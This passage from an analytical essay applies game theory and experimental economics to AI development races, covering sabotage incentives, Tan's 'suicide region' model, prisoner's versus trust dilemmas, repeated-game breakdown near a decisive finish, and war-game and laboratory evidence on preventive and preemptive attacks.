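A party that learns it is far behind may also give up. Emery and colleagues cite research in which competitors who know they are behind try less hard than those who are behind without knowing it. They also cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. News of a large gap could therefore reduce the danger in a commercial race but increase it in a race between hostile governments.

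Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, which would mean that a team prefers a disaster to a rival's success. A government might feel this way about a rival's decisive advantage. It would then have no reason of its own to take precautions to protect a world in which it had lost.

### Harming the rival

Everything so far concerns how fast and how carefully each party does its own work, but a party can also slow down the other's. The economist Edward Lazear studied this among employees in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). He and Sherwin Rosen had earlier developed the theory of tournaments, in which people compete for a promotion and only their relative performance counts. A larger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's makes them work harder. Lazear added that an employee can also win by making a colleague perform worse, and that a larger gap encourages this too.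 He concluded that firms may do well to keep pay fairly equal where employees can hurt one another's work.

An employee considering sabotage weighs its downsides, including the risk of punishment, against its expected gain, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes. Suppose the downsides amount to 8, sabotage raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the winner gets 100. If the loser gets 40, the expected gain is 0.1 × 60 = 6, so sabotage is not worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if the loser gets nothing, because the expected gain rises to 10. A decisive advantage widens the gap because the winner gains more and the loser may also forfeit what it had before the race. If losing were worth −50, the expected gain would be 15.

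Lazear's contestants start as equals, so his theory does not show whether the party behind has more reason to cheat. Suppose that in the earlier example the party behind sticks to the safe project but can also set the leader back by 1 unit. If it is 1 unit behind, its chance of winning rises from 16 to 50 per cent. If it is 3 units behind, its chance rises only from 0.1 to about 2 per cent, and it would need to set the leader back by 3 units for even odds. Minor sabotage therefore helps most in a close race, and a party far behind gains little unless it can do serious damage. The leader also has a reason to sabotage its rival, because if it is 1 unit ahead, setting the rival back by another unit raises its chance of winning from 84 to 98 per cent.

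A third competitor would weaken the motive to sabotage the leader. Whoever does it takes the whole risk of punishment, but every competitor behind the leader benefits, so each may prefer to let someone else do it. The best-known models of an AI race between states have only two players, so they leave this out.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, includes sabotage among the moves in such a race. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies would grow most if both governments cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then allowed for "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, for repeated play and for preemptive strikes, and found that each addition made the competition less stable.

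The party behind can also catch up by theft, which good security might prevent. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma in this for an American superintelligence project. If spies can steal the research, China can keep pace and the project produces no lasting lead. If they can't, China loses a way of catching up without war and has more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to a few secure sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack. They consider a rival that doesn't attack because it expects to win the race, but this requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for safety. They do not derive their argument from a formal model, so it remains uncertain how far a government would treat theft as a substitute for force.

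### Racing at an expected loss

Investors usually wait longer when a mistake would cost more. Economists model this with real-options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as an option that the owner can exercise now or later. Waiting has value because the owner may learn something useful before deciding. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines what happens when a rival can take the prize first and a mistake by either party harms both.

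In Tan's model two states are developing AGI, and its value *V* changes unpredictably over time. The first state to deploy pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. The other state gets a share *S* of the value if the system is safe. Their payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
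- Letting the rival deploy: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines include the same expected loss from the disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it doesn't affect a state's choice between them. Deploying first is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large the disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects a net loss.

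In an invented example, the cost *I* is 10, the chance of safety is one half, the loss from a disaster is 100 and the loser's share is zero. The suicide region then covers AGI values from 20 to 120. If AGI is worth 60, the payoff from deploying first is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30, and the payoff from letting the rival deploy is −50, so the state deploys. If the loss from a disaster is 200 instead, the two payoffs become −80 and −100. The state still prefers to go first by 20, and the region now extends to 220.

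Fear of a disaster can speed up the race. If a state believes its own system is safer than its rival's, going first seems to protect everyone, and the advantage of going first grows with *D*. Tan therefore expects that a serious AI accident would do little to slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs. Tan also sees the faster competition between the United States and China in 2024 and 2025 as consistent with the model. This is weak evidence for the model, because governments that considered a disaster unlikely would have behaved the same way.

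The main remedy Tan proposes is to share the prize. The suicide region disappears once the loser's share reaches

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

In the example this is 50/110, or about 45 per cent, and it approaches one half as the disaster gets worse. The loser would have to receive almost as much as the winner. Such a promise faces the commitment problem, since a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay. Tan also proposes a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying a system without safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D*, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

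The two states in the equations are equals, but Tan separately discusses what a lagging state might do if inspections showed how far ahead its rival was. Early in the race, inspections would be calming, because a leader that could see nobody was close would have time for safety work. Near the end, they could cause what Tan calls a "breakout", in which the state behind rushes out an unsafe system before the leader can deploy. Only a state with a nearly finished system could do this, and one further behind would have to rely on sabotage or force.

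### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Tan's result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares going first only with letting the rival go first, not with both sides waiting. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating whatever the state does.

The result changes if the example allows both states to wait. If both wait, each gets 0, which is better than the −30 from deploying alone. Suppose that when both rush, each is equally likely to be first, so each gets −40 on average. A state then does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that its rival will also wait is more than one in four. If the disaster means a loss of 200 instead of 100, a chance of more than one in nine is enough. So when both sides can hold back, a worse disaster makes restraint easier to sustain, which is the opposite of what Tan found.

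*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also published by RAND, includes that opportunity in its model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both face an expected harm *c* from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

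A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c* and a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 20 per cent chance of beating a fast one. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives one country's expected payoffs when the shared cost is below or above 24.

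| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, the rival holds back | 74 | 44 |
| It holds back, the rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

With a shared cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. With a cost of 40, a country holds back if it expects its rival to, but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates, because it will bear the shared cost in any case. If a second hasty programme added more than 24 to the expected cost, holding back would be better even against a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues list this added danger from a second programme among the changes to their assumptions that could alter the result.

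Which of the two games applies therefore depends on whether the gain from racing alone exceeds the danger it creates for the racer. A decisive advantage makes first place more valuable and second place worse, which by itself favours a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they think the danger grows with the prize. An AI able to defeat every army would be the worst to lose control of, and progress too fast for rivals to respond would also leave little time for safety work. In the example, restraint is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 0.3 times the gap between first and second place. Root likewise found that counting the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could make cooperation possible.

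None of these researchers has measured the danger, and governments may disagree about it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same payoffs. If only one country thinks the danger is small, it will accelerate, and the other will then do better to accelerate too. A trust dilemma can turn into a race even when one government is right about the risks and would have preferred to hold back.

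Abraham and colleagues also treat the countries as equals, but a country that is behind has different incentives. Suppose accelerating would raise its chance of being first only from 5 to 10 per cent. With the same prizes, that gain is worth 0.05 × 80 = 4, so a shared loss of 10 would be enough to deter it from accelerating. If sabotaging the leader could restore even odds, its chance would rise from 5 to 50 per cent, a gain worth 0.45 × 80 = 36. A country that is far behind may therefore have little reason to cut corners in its own laboratories and a strong reason to attack its rival's, unless it expects to lose more than 36 from retaliation.

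## Repeated games: why agreed rules weaken near the end of a race

The race models mostly reduce each side's conduct to a single choice. Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so a side that breaks a rule today may lose the other's cooperation for years. Fear of that loss can keep both sides to the rules even when no court or police force enforces them. That fear weakens when the dealings are about to end, and a race for a decisive advantage could end them permanently.

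### How rules hold without an enforcer

Suppose two sides repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a side gets *T* if it cheats while the other keeps the rules, *R* if both keep them, *P* if both cheat, and *S* if it keeps them while the other cheats, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. As before, a discount factor δ reduces the value of each later round.

Each side keeps the rules until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy Grim, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe it as the strongest possible punishment for cheating. Against a rival that plays Grim, a side that always keeps the rules gets *R* in every round, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A side that cheats gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which adds up to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the rules is at least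 as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. A side that values the next round less than half as much as this one will cheat.

Parties can give future rounds less weight because they are impatient or because those rounds may never happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it makes little mathematical difference which reason applies, so one number, the effective discount factor, can cover both. If the discount factor for impatience is 0.95 and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, the effective factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and restraint holds. If the chance of ending is 50 per cent, the effective factor is 0.475, and restraint fails.

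The table gives more cases. The last column shows, for *S* = 0, the minimum probability a side must assign to its rival playing Grim, rather than cheating in every round, for keeping the rules to be the better choice.

| Chance each round that the race ends | Effective factor | Value of keeping the rules | Value of cheating | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 60 | 24 | 3% |
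| 10% | 0.855 | 20.7 | 10.9 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.665 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 34% |
| 40% | 0.57 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 5.7 | 5.9 | No level is enough |

Restraint becomes harder to sustain as the chance of the race ending rises, and impossible once that chance passes about 47 per cent. At 10 per cent, a government can keep to the rules even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, but at 40 per cent it needs to be fairly sure that its rival is honest.

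Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from laboratory games in 15 papers. Among people who had already played six repeated games, 49 per cent cooperated in the first round of the seventh when the condition held, and 14 per cent when it did not.

In a trust dilemma, *R* is greater than *T*, so a side that expects the other to show restraint has no reason to cheat, even in the last round. The argument here therefore applies only to races that are still prisoner's dilemmas at the end.

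### When the finish comes into view

If both sides know which round is the last, they will cheat in it, because there is no later round in which to punish them. Each side also has nothing to lose by cheating in the second-to-last round, since the other will cheat in the last round regardless. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

Cooperation can break down even without a fixed last date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosophers Neal Becker and Ann Cudd with the point that the chance of another round only has to become small and stay small. In the example, suppose both sides can foresee a round after which the chance of ending will always exceed 47 per cent. They expect cheating from that round on, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to earlier rounds,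 so the agreement can unravel long before that round arrives.

Secrecy weakens restraint further. The calculation above assumes that a side discovers cheating after one round, but a breach can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. If discovery takes *n* rounds, the cheater collects *T* in each of them, and restraint holds only if δⁿ is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With a factor of 0.95 and no end in sight, restraint survives a delay of up to 13 rounds. With a 10 per cent chance of the race ending each round, it survives a delay of only four. An inspection system that was fast enough in the early years may therefore be too slow later, even if it still detects breaches just as quickly.

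These figures also assume that a side's behaviour during the race does not affect what it gets afterwards. Suppose a side that has kept the rules gets a bonus when the race ends, perhaps because the winner treats it better or because other countries still trust it. If the race is certain to end after this round, cheating gains 2 now, and a bonus of just over 2.1 in the next round is enough to prevent it. If the chance of the race ending is 50 per cent, a bonus of about 0.2 is enough.

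Restraint can fail even when the end of the race seems distant, if cheating earlier would leave a side better placed at the finish. Suppose the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each round, and a round of mutual restraint is worth 3. Cheating is then the better choice if it improves a side's final position by more than about 15. Avoiding a permanent defeat could easily be worth that much.

### The loser's calculation

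For a party that expects to lose, this improvement is the main attraction of breaking the rules. Lazear's reasoning about sabotage extends to theft and violence, with the penalty counted separately from the cost of the act. Let *V* be the value of averting defeat, *L* the value of suffering it, and *s* the amount by which the act raises the chance of averting it. The act costs *k*, the chance of being caught is *d* and the penalty is *F*. Breaking the rules pays when

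*s*(*V* − *L*) > *k* + *dF*

Suppose the party is sure to lose if it does nothing, and the act has a 10 per cent chance of saving it. If the party values averting defeat at 100 and suffering it at 5, the expected gain is 0.1 × 95 = 9.5. If the act also reduces its payoff by 2 and the chance of being caught is one half, only a penalty above 15 will deter it. A penalty that large cannot be imposed on a defeated party, which has only 5 left to lose.

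The table keeps the other numbers fixed and changes what the party would still have after a defeat.

| Value of defeat | Expected gain from the act | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 15 |
| 0 | 10 | 16 |

If a company would keep 60 after losing, the threat of a modest fine is enough to make it follow the agreed rules. The less it would keep, the larger the penalty has to be, and the less there is to take. In this example, threats to penalize a party after it loses stop working once it would keep less than about 13.

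A punisher could also target a party whose act succeeded, which would have 100 to lose. But even if a party that was caught lost everything whether or not its act had worked, the average penalty would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, slightly less than the 15 required.

### What the economics of crime adds

The economist Gary Becker reasoned about ordinary offenders in much the same way in his paper *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. In his view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things. A losing party expects defeat if it keeps to the rules, so it may break rules that it followed willingly when it was ahead.

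Becker also compared catching more offenders with punishing them more harshly. If offenders care only about the average result, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and get the same deterrence for less money. This works only if the punishment can be increased. Against a party with only 5 left to lose, the punisher has to rely on detection. In the example, even certain detection fails, because the party would lose 2 + 5 = 7 by acting but expect to gain 9.5.

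Detection deters cheating more if a party can be punished even when its cheating succeeds. If being caught means losing everything whether or not the cheating works, a chance of detection above about 52 per cent is enough to deter it. But somebody must then be able to punish a party that has just escaped defeat, and perhaps nobody could if cheating had given that party the decisive advantage.

George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) describes a further limit on harsh penalties. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as murder, someone who has committed the assault has no extra reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence, the added penalty that discourages a person from choosing the worse of two offences.

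A decisive defeat takes nearly everything even from a party that has broken no rule, so it can remove marginal deterrence and also affects which rule the party breaks. Suppose an open attack has a 30 per cent chance of averting defeat, uses up 10 points and is certain to be detected, while the theft in the earlier example uses up 2 points and is detected half the time. If the penalty for either is the party's last 5 points, the expected net gain is 9.5 − 2 − 2.5 = 5 from theft and 28.5 − 10 − 5 = 13.5 from the attack, so a party that has decided to cheat will choose the attack, the more dangerous act.

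Stigler argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since obeying the law then protects people less. A leader that sanctions its rival on mere suspicion can likewise encourage cheating, because a rival that expects sanctions anyway has less to lose by breaking the rules.

Both economists wrote about individuals under a government, and their offenders usually have something to go back to. Their logic applies to states better than their policy advice does, because the advice depends on a police force that can impose any penalty the law sets.

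### Why election losers accept defeat

Political parties also face contests in which the loser might do better by fighting. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski asks why losing parties usually accept the result. To isolate the reason, he imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin, so voters have no say and nobody feels a duty to obey the majority. The losers may still comply, even though they would gain in the short run by rebelling, because they expect to win a later toss. The winners may agree to toss the coin again because refusing would provoke violent resistance.

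In his model, a loser accepts defeat if its small share now plus the value of all future rounds exceeds what it could expect from rebellion. An invented example shows that even a small chance of winning later can be enough. In each term the winner takes 0.7 of a prize and the loser 0.3, the discount factor is 0.9, and rebellion is worth 3.5 in total. If whichever party is in government has an even chance of winning each later contest, accepting defeat is worth 4.8. If that party wins nine times out of ten, accepting defeat is still worth about 4.3. If it is certain to win every contest, accepting defeat is worth only 3, and the loser rebels.

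A decisive advantage would eliminate the next contest. It would also make losing the current one worse. In Przeworski's account, governments refrain from taking everything partly because they fear a revolt, and a winner with overwhelming force would have little to fear. The winner also could not credibly promise moderation. Przeworski argues that a dictator cannot bind itself not to use its advantage to weaken its opponents further, which is the same commitment problem within a single country.

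A party that complies after losing an election can still rebel after the next one, but it may never have another chance to resist once a rival gains a decisive technological advantage. It therefore has to decide whether to comply before the race is over.

Losers also learn something from elections about their chances in a fight. Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles", because a large majority would probably win a civil war if everyone were equally armed. He notes that this stops being true once warfare becomes professional and technical. A technology race is an equally poor guide to who would win a fight, since the side that is behind may still have the stronger army.

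The record of democracies loosely fits Przeworski's argument. He reports that they fall more often when one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and that they are most stable when the head of government changes more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Both findings suggest that losers comply more readily when power actually changes hands. But national income matters much more. When he wrote, no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, whatever the balance between its parties. People in rich countries may have too much to lose from violence, even when they expect a long time in opposition. The same could hold for a prosperous country that is losing a technology race.

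### What can keep the rules alive

The argument is weakest where the losing party still needs people outside the race. A company that steals a rival's research needs customers, lenders and staff whoever finishes first, and a state that attacks a rival's laboratory still needs trading partners and allies. How these outsiders treat the cheater afterwards acts like the bonus in the earlier example, where a value of just over 2.1 preserved restraint even in the final round. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of models of large populations, emphasises that cooperation depends on what people know about each other and on which rewards and punishments are feasible. Outsiders therefore have to find out about the breach and be able to respond to it. They could still respond if the winner gained an advantage over one neighbour, but might not be able to if it gained an advantage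 over the whole world, because the winner could then decide whom they trade with.

Domestic law deters the people who would carry out the act. An engineer whose company loses the race keeps most of what she has, because she can find another job, and a prison sentence would be far worse for her than the company's defeat. If she values the company's victory at 100 and its defeat at 80, a 10 per cent chance of averting defeat is worth 2 to her. That only offsets the 2 she would lose by acting, before counting the penalty. A company close to ruin may therefore find nobody willing to break the law for it. This protection is much weaker when the government orders the act, since it can promise not to prosecute and may punish those who refuse.

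Doubt about the end date also helps sustain cooperation. Backward induction requires each side to know when cheating will become worthwhile, to know that the other side knows it too, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these assumptions implausible and observes that people playing a long game of fixed length behave much as they do in one with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. It also describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues, who showed that both players may cooperate until close to the end if one thinks there is some chance that the other will copy its last move. The same models also allow outcomes with very little cooperation, so doubt does not guarantee restraint.

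A government may also doubt that the end of the race will be decisive. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance in each round that somebody will reach superintelligence, but thinks that only one such success in five would end normal dealings between the rivals. The chance that those dealings end in any given round is then 10 per cent, and on the earlier numbers restraint holds. If its officials become convinced that the first success will certainly end normal dealings, the chance returns to 50 per cent and restraint fails.

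## Experiments and war games

The formal models assume that each side calculates correctly and cares only about its own payoff. Researchers have tested these assumptions by paying students to bargain, arm and sabotage one another, and by asking people to act out an AI race. More recently, they have put language models in charge of fictional nuclear powers. Students cannot gain a decisive advantage in an hour-long session, so each experiment reproduces only part of the problem, such as a coming loss of power or the fear of a first strike.

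### Bargaining while power shifts

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's account of preventive war on 72 students in 2009. They received $10 for turning up and $1 for every point they earned. In each round, a pair had one point to divide. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight took 0.2 points from each player and gave the winner the whole point in that round and every later one. The declining player had a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 30 per cent chance from the second round on.

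After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 70 per cent chance of another round in the long version and 30 per cent in the short one. Half the students played each version. In the long version, fighting at once was worth about 2.13 points on average to the declining player, while the best peace the rising player could credibly offer was worth about 1.56. In the short version, fighting was worth 0.8 and peace up to 1.07. A declining player who cared only about points should therefore always have fought in the long version and accepted any first offer of at least 0.73 in the short one.

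In the second half of the experiment, once the students had some practice, declining players rejected 63 per cent of first offers in the long version and 51 per cent in the short one. This difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). It was much clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, which they rejected 61 per cent of the time in the long version and 35 per cent in the short one. In the first half, they already rejected these large offers more often in the long version (43 per cent against 24), but the overall rejection rates were almost equal, at 54 per cent in the long version and 55 per cent in the short one.

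A longer future encourages restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here it had the opposite effect, because a declining player who kept the peace would have to accept worse terms for longer. The two effects can compete in a real race. A party that expects to keep dealing with its rival has a relationship to protect, but also more to fear from a rival that will soon dictate the terms.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment with 470 students in Nanjing that tested several ways of preventing the attack. The game had only two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. A fight in either stage was for all 20 tokens and normally cost each player 5. Only the declining player could start a fight, so fear of being attacked could not be a reason to attack.

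In the basic version, the declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second. Fighting at once was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage and would have no reason to give anything in the second, so the theory predicts an attack every time. With a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first stage, fighting was worth 9 tokens, and the theory predicts that an offer of 9 would keep the peace.

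| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Attacks in first stage | Attacks after a first offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Attack | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Players chat before each game | Attack | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same two players throughout | Attack | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
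| Fighting costs 1 token each | Attack | 71.8% | 65.2% |

Attacks became rarer when the power shift was smaller, when promises were binding and when fighting cost more, as the theory predicts. But behaviour changed gradually, with no sudden switch from war to peace. One reason is that the students had little to gain from making the right decision. In the basic version, fighting was worth on average only one token (about three US cents) more than the best possible offer of 10 tokens, and it carried a one-in-five chance of losing 5 tokens, so a cautious student could sensibly accept the offer.

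The rising players behaved much as Fearon and Powell would expect. In the basic version, they offered an average of 8.3 tokens while they were weak and 0.47 once they were strong. They could announce their second-stage offer in advance, but these announcements had no measurable effect on whether the declining players attacked.

Binding promises helped less than they should have, partly because rising players often offered too little. In 42 per cent of cases, their combined offer for the two stages was below the 11 tokens that fighting was worth. Even when they offered 11 or more, declining players attacked 32 per cent of the time.

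Conversation helped more, although nothing the players said was binding. Pairs who had talked often settled on an equal split, with either all 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. A first offer of 5 led to an attack 66 per cent of the time in the basic version but 31 per cent after a chat. The theory predicted that the declining player would expect to get nothing in the second stage and so would still attack.

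In 11 per cent of the basic games that reached the second stage, declining players also fought after power had shifted, even though fighting then would leave them worse off on average. Nearly all of these fights followed offers totalling less than half of the tokens. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players cared enough about fairness to accept that loss. A party that has already lost may therefore resist terms it finds insulting, which models of pure self-interest leave out.

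### Striking first out of fear

In the bargaining games the attacker hoped to win something, but in other experiments the only reason to attack is the fear of being attacked first. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each of two players a button for attacking the other. Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the study, gives the payoffs. If neither player pressed the button, both got 1,500 points. A player who pressed it lost 100 points, while the other player lost 1,000 and could no longer attack.

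Neither player could profit from an attack, and both did best if neither attacked, as in a trust dilemma. But a player who saw more than a 10 per cent chance of being attacked would do better to attack first, because attacking lost them 100 points, while a risk above 10 per cent of losing 1,000 meant a larger expected loss. A significant share of the participants attacked. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, confirmed that fear caused such attacks and spite did not. It made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group, but the experimenters had created the groups for the study.

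*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a longer game with a much harsher attack. Players built up earnings over many rounds, and either could "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim lost all its earnings so far and most of its possible future earnings, and could no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that as many as 80 per cent of the players in this game struck. Mutual trust made attacks much less common.

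The 2019 study added an arms race to this game. Its 228 students at Monash University in Australia played in fixed pairs and earned AU$31.50 on average. For 12 rounds each player earned a few dollars from lotteries and could buy one "rocket" per round for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, it wiped out the victim's earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. A striker with fewer rockets destroyed only themselves, and a strike between equals destroyed both players. Two purely selfish and rational players would never have bought a rocket or struck.

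| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 45% |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Half-rocket lead, and the players can trade | 26 | 27% |

When rockets were visible and the players started level, 12 of the 29 pairs stayed level by buying a rocket in every round. In the other 17, one player fell behind, and in 13 of those the player ahead attacked, usually at once. In a survey afterwards, 82 per cent of the students who had bought rockets in the equal-start versions said they had wanted protection, and fewer than 5 per cent said they had wanted to attack.

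Under the rules, the player who was behind could not attack successfully, so this game tests the leader's fear of being overtaken rather than the desperation of a losing party. That fear was strongest when the lead was small. In the version where one player started ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. In four pairs, the player who started ahead neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the other player overtook and destroyed him. A leader who had heard of those cases would find it harder not to strike.

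Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer in the experiment, whereas secrecy can provoke an attack in the bargaining models. The results probably differ because a student who struck a better-armed opponent destroyed himself, while a state that bombs a harmless laboratory usually survives its mistake. Secrecy did not stop the arms race, since the students' average spending on rockets was about the same whether or not the other player could see the rockets.

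Trade was the most effective way to reduce strikes when the players started unequal. In that version, the players could share AU$7 in each round if they agreed on how to divide it, which was more than their lotteries would pay them. A strike would have ended the trade, and the share of pairs in which a strike occurred fell from 70 to 27 per cent. In peaceful pairs, nearly 90 per cent of demands were for exactly half. Contrary to what the bargaining models suggest, the stronger player mostly did not use the rockets to demand more.

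### As a known end approaches

Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma support the claim that agreed rules weaken near the end. Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games of a fixed, known length with games that ended at random but lasted equally long on average. According to Tingley's summary, people cooperated more because the game might continue, not merely because it had more rounds. When the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, students cooperated in about 38 per cent of their choices, against about 9 per cent in games played only once. When they knew there would be four rounds, cooperation fell from roughly a third in the first round to about a tenth in the last.

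Backward induction predicts no cooperation even in the first of those four rounds. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) examines why people cooperate more than this. It reanalyses earlier experiments and reports new ones with games of four or eight rounds, which each student played many times with different partners. Students learned to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and then cheat. With experience they cheated earlier and earlier, since each learned to do so just before the other would.

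The unravelling was slow, and governments can't practise a race for a decisive technology 20 times. If they behave like beginners, restraint may last longer than the theory predicts. But the students learned to defect by watching partners defect, and officials can learn to do so from history or from an adviser who knows the theory. Tingley found tentative evidence of this in a separate group of students who took part for course credit. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

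### Sabotage at work and on the mat

Experimental evidence also supports Lazear's prediction that bigger prizes encourage sabotage. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch had some participants act as employers and set the pay of others, who competed as workers. When the gap between the winner's and the loser's pay was larger, workers put in more effort but also damaged one another's output more. They did less damage when the instructions called the act "sabotage" instead of using a neutral term. Letting employers and workers talk also reduced the damage when they agreed on more equal pay in return for higher output.

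The effect of the label suggests that people avoid some acts because they recognise them as wrong, whatever the payoff. This restraint may not carry over well to states. A government that steals a rival's research can call the theft intelligence work, and the officials involved may be proud of it.

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm had students do real work, preparing and addressing envelopes. In some versions, the students also counted and graded one another's output. A prize for the best worker raised effort when an outsider judged the work. When competitors judged it, they marked each other down, and effort fell below the level under ordinary piece rates because workers expected to be cheated. Merely expecting sabotage can therefore hold back progress. A laboratory that expects to lose its work to thieves or saboteurs has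 less reason to invest in it, or must spend part of its budget on guards.

Competitors outside the laboratory respond to penalties too. Loukas Balafoutas, Florian Lindner and Matthias Sutter studied judo world championships in a 2012 paper also titled *Sabotage in Tournaments*. Judo fighters can try to win by attacking or by illegally obstructing their opponent's attacks, which referees penalise. After a rule change reduced the penalties, fighters obstructed more. They were elite athletes competing for titles they had trained for years to win, rather than students playing for small sums. The comparison with a race for a decisive technology is limited, however, because a judo fighter who loses can compete again the following year and a referee has authority over both fighters.

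### War games about AI

War games put people closer to the decision governments might face. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to develop and how to treat one another. Facilitators run the game and tell the players how events unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

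Races between teams repeatedly destabilized the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to make robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard international cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe in the game, although the interests of companies and their governments sometimes differed.

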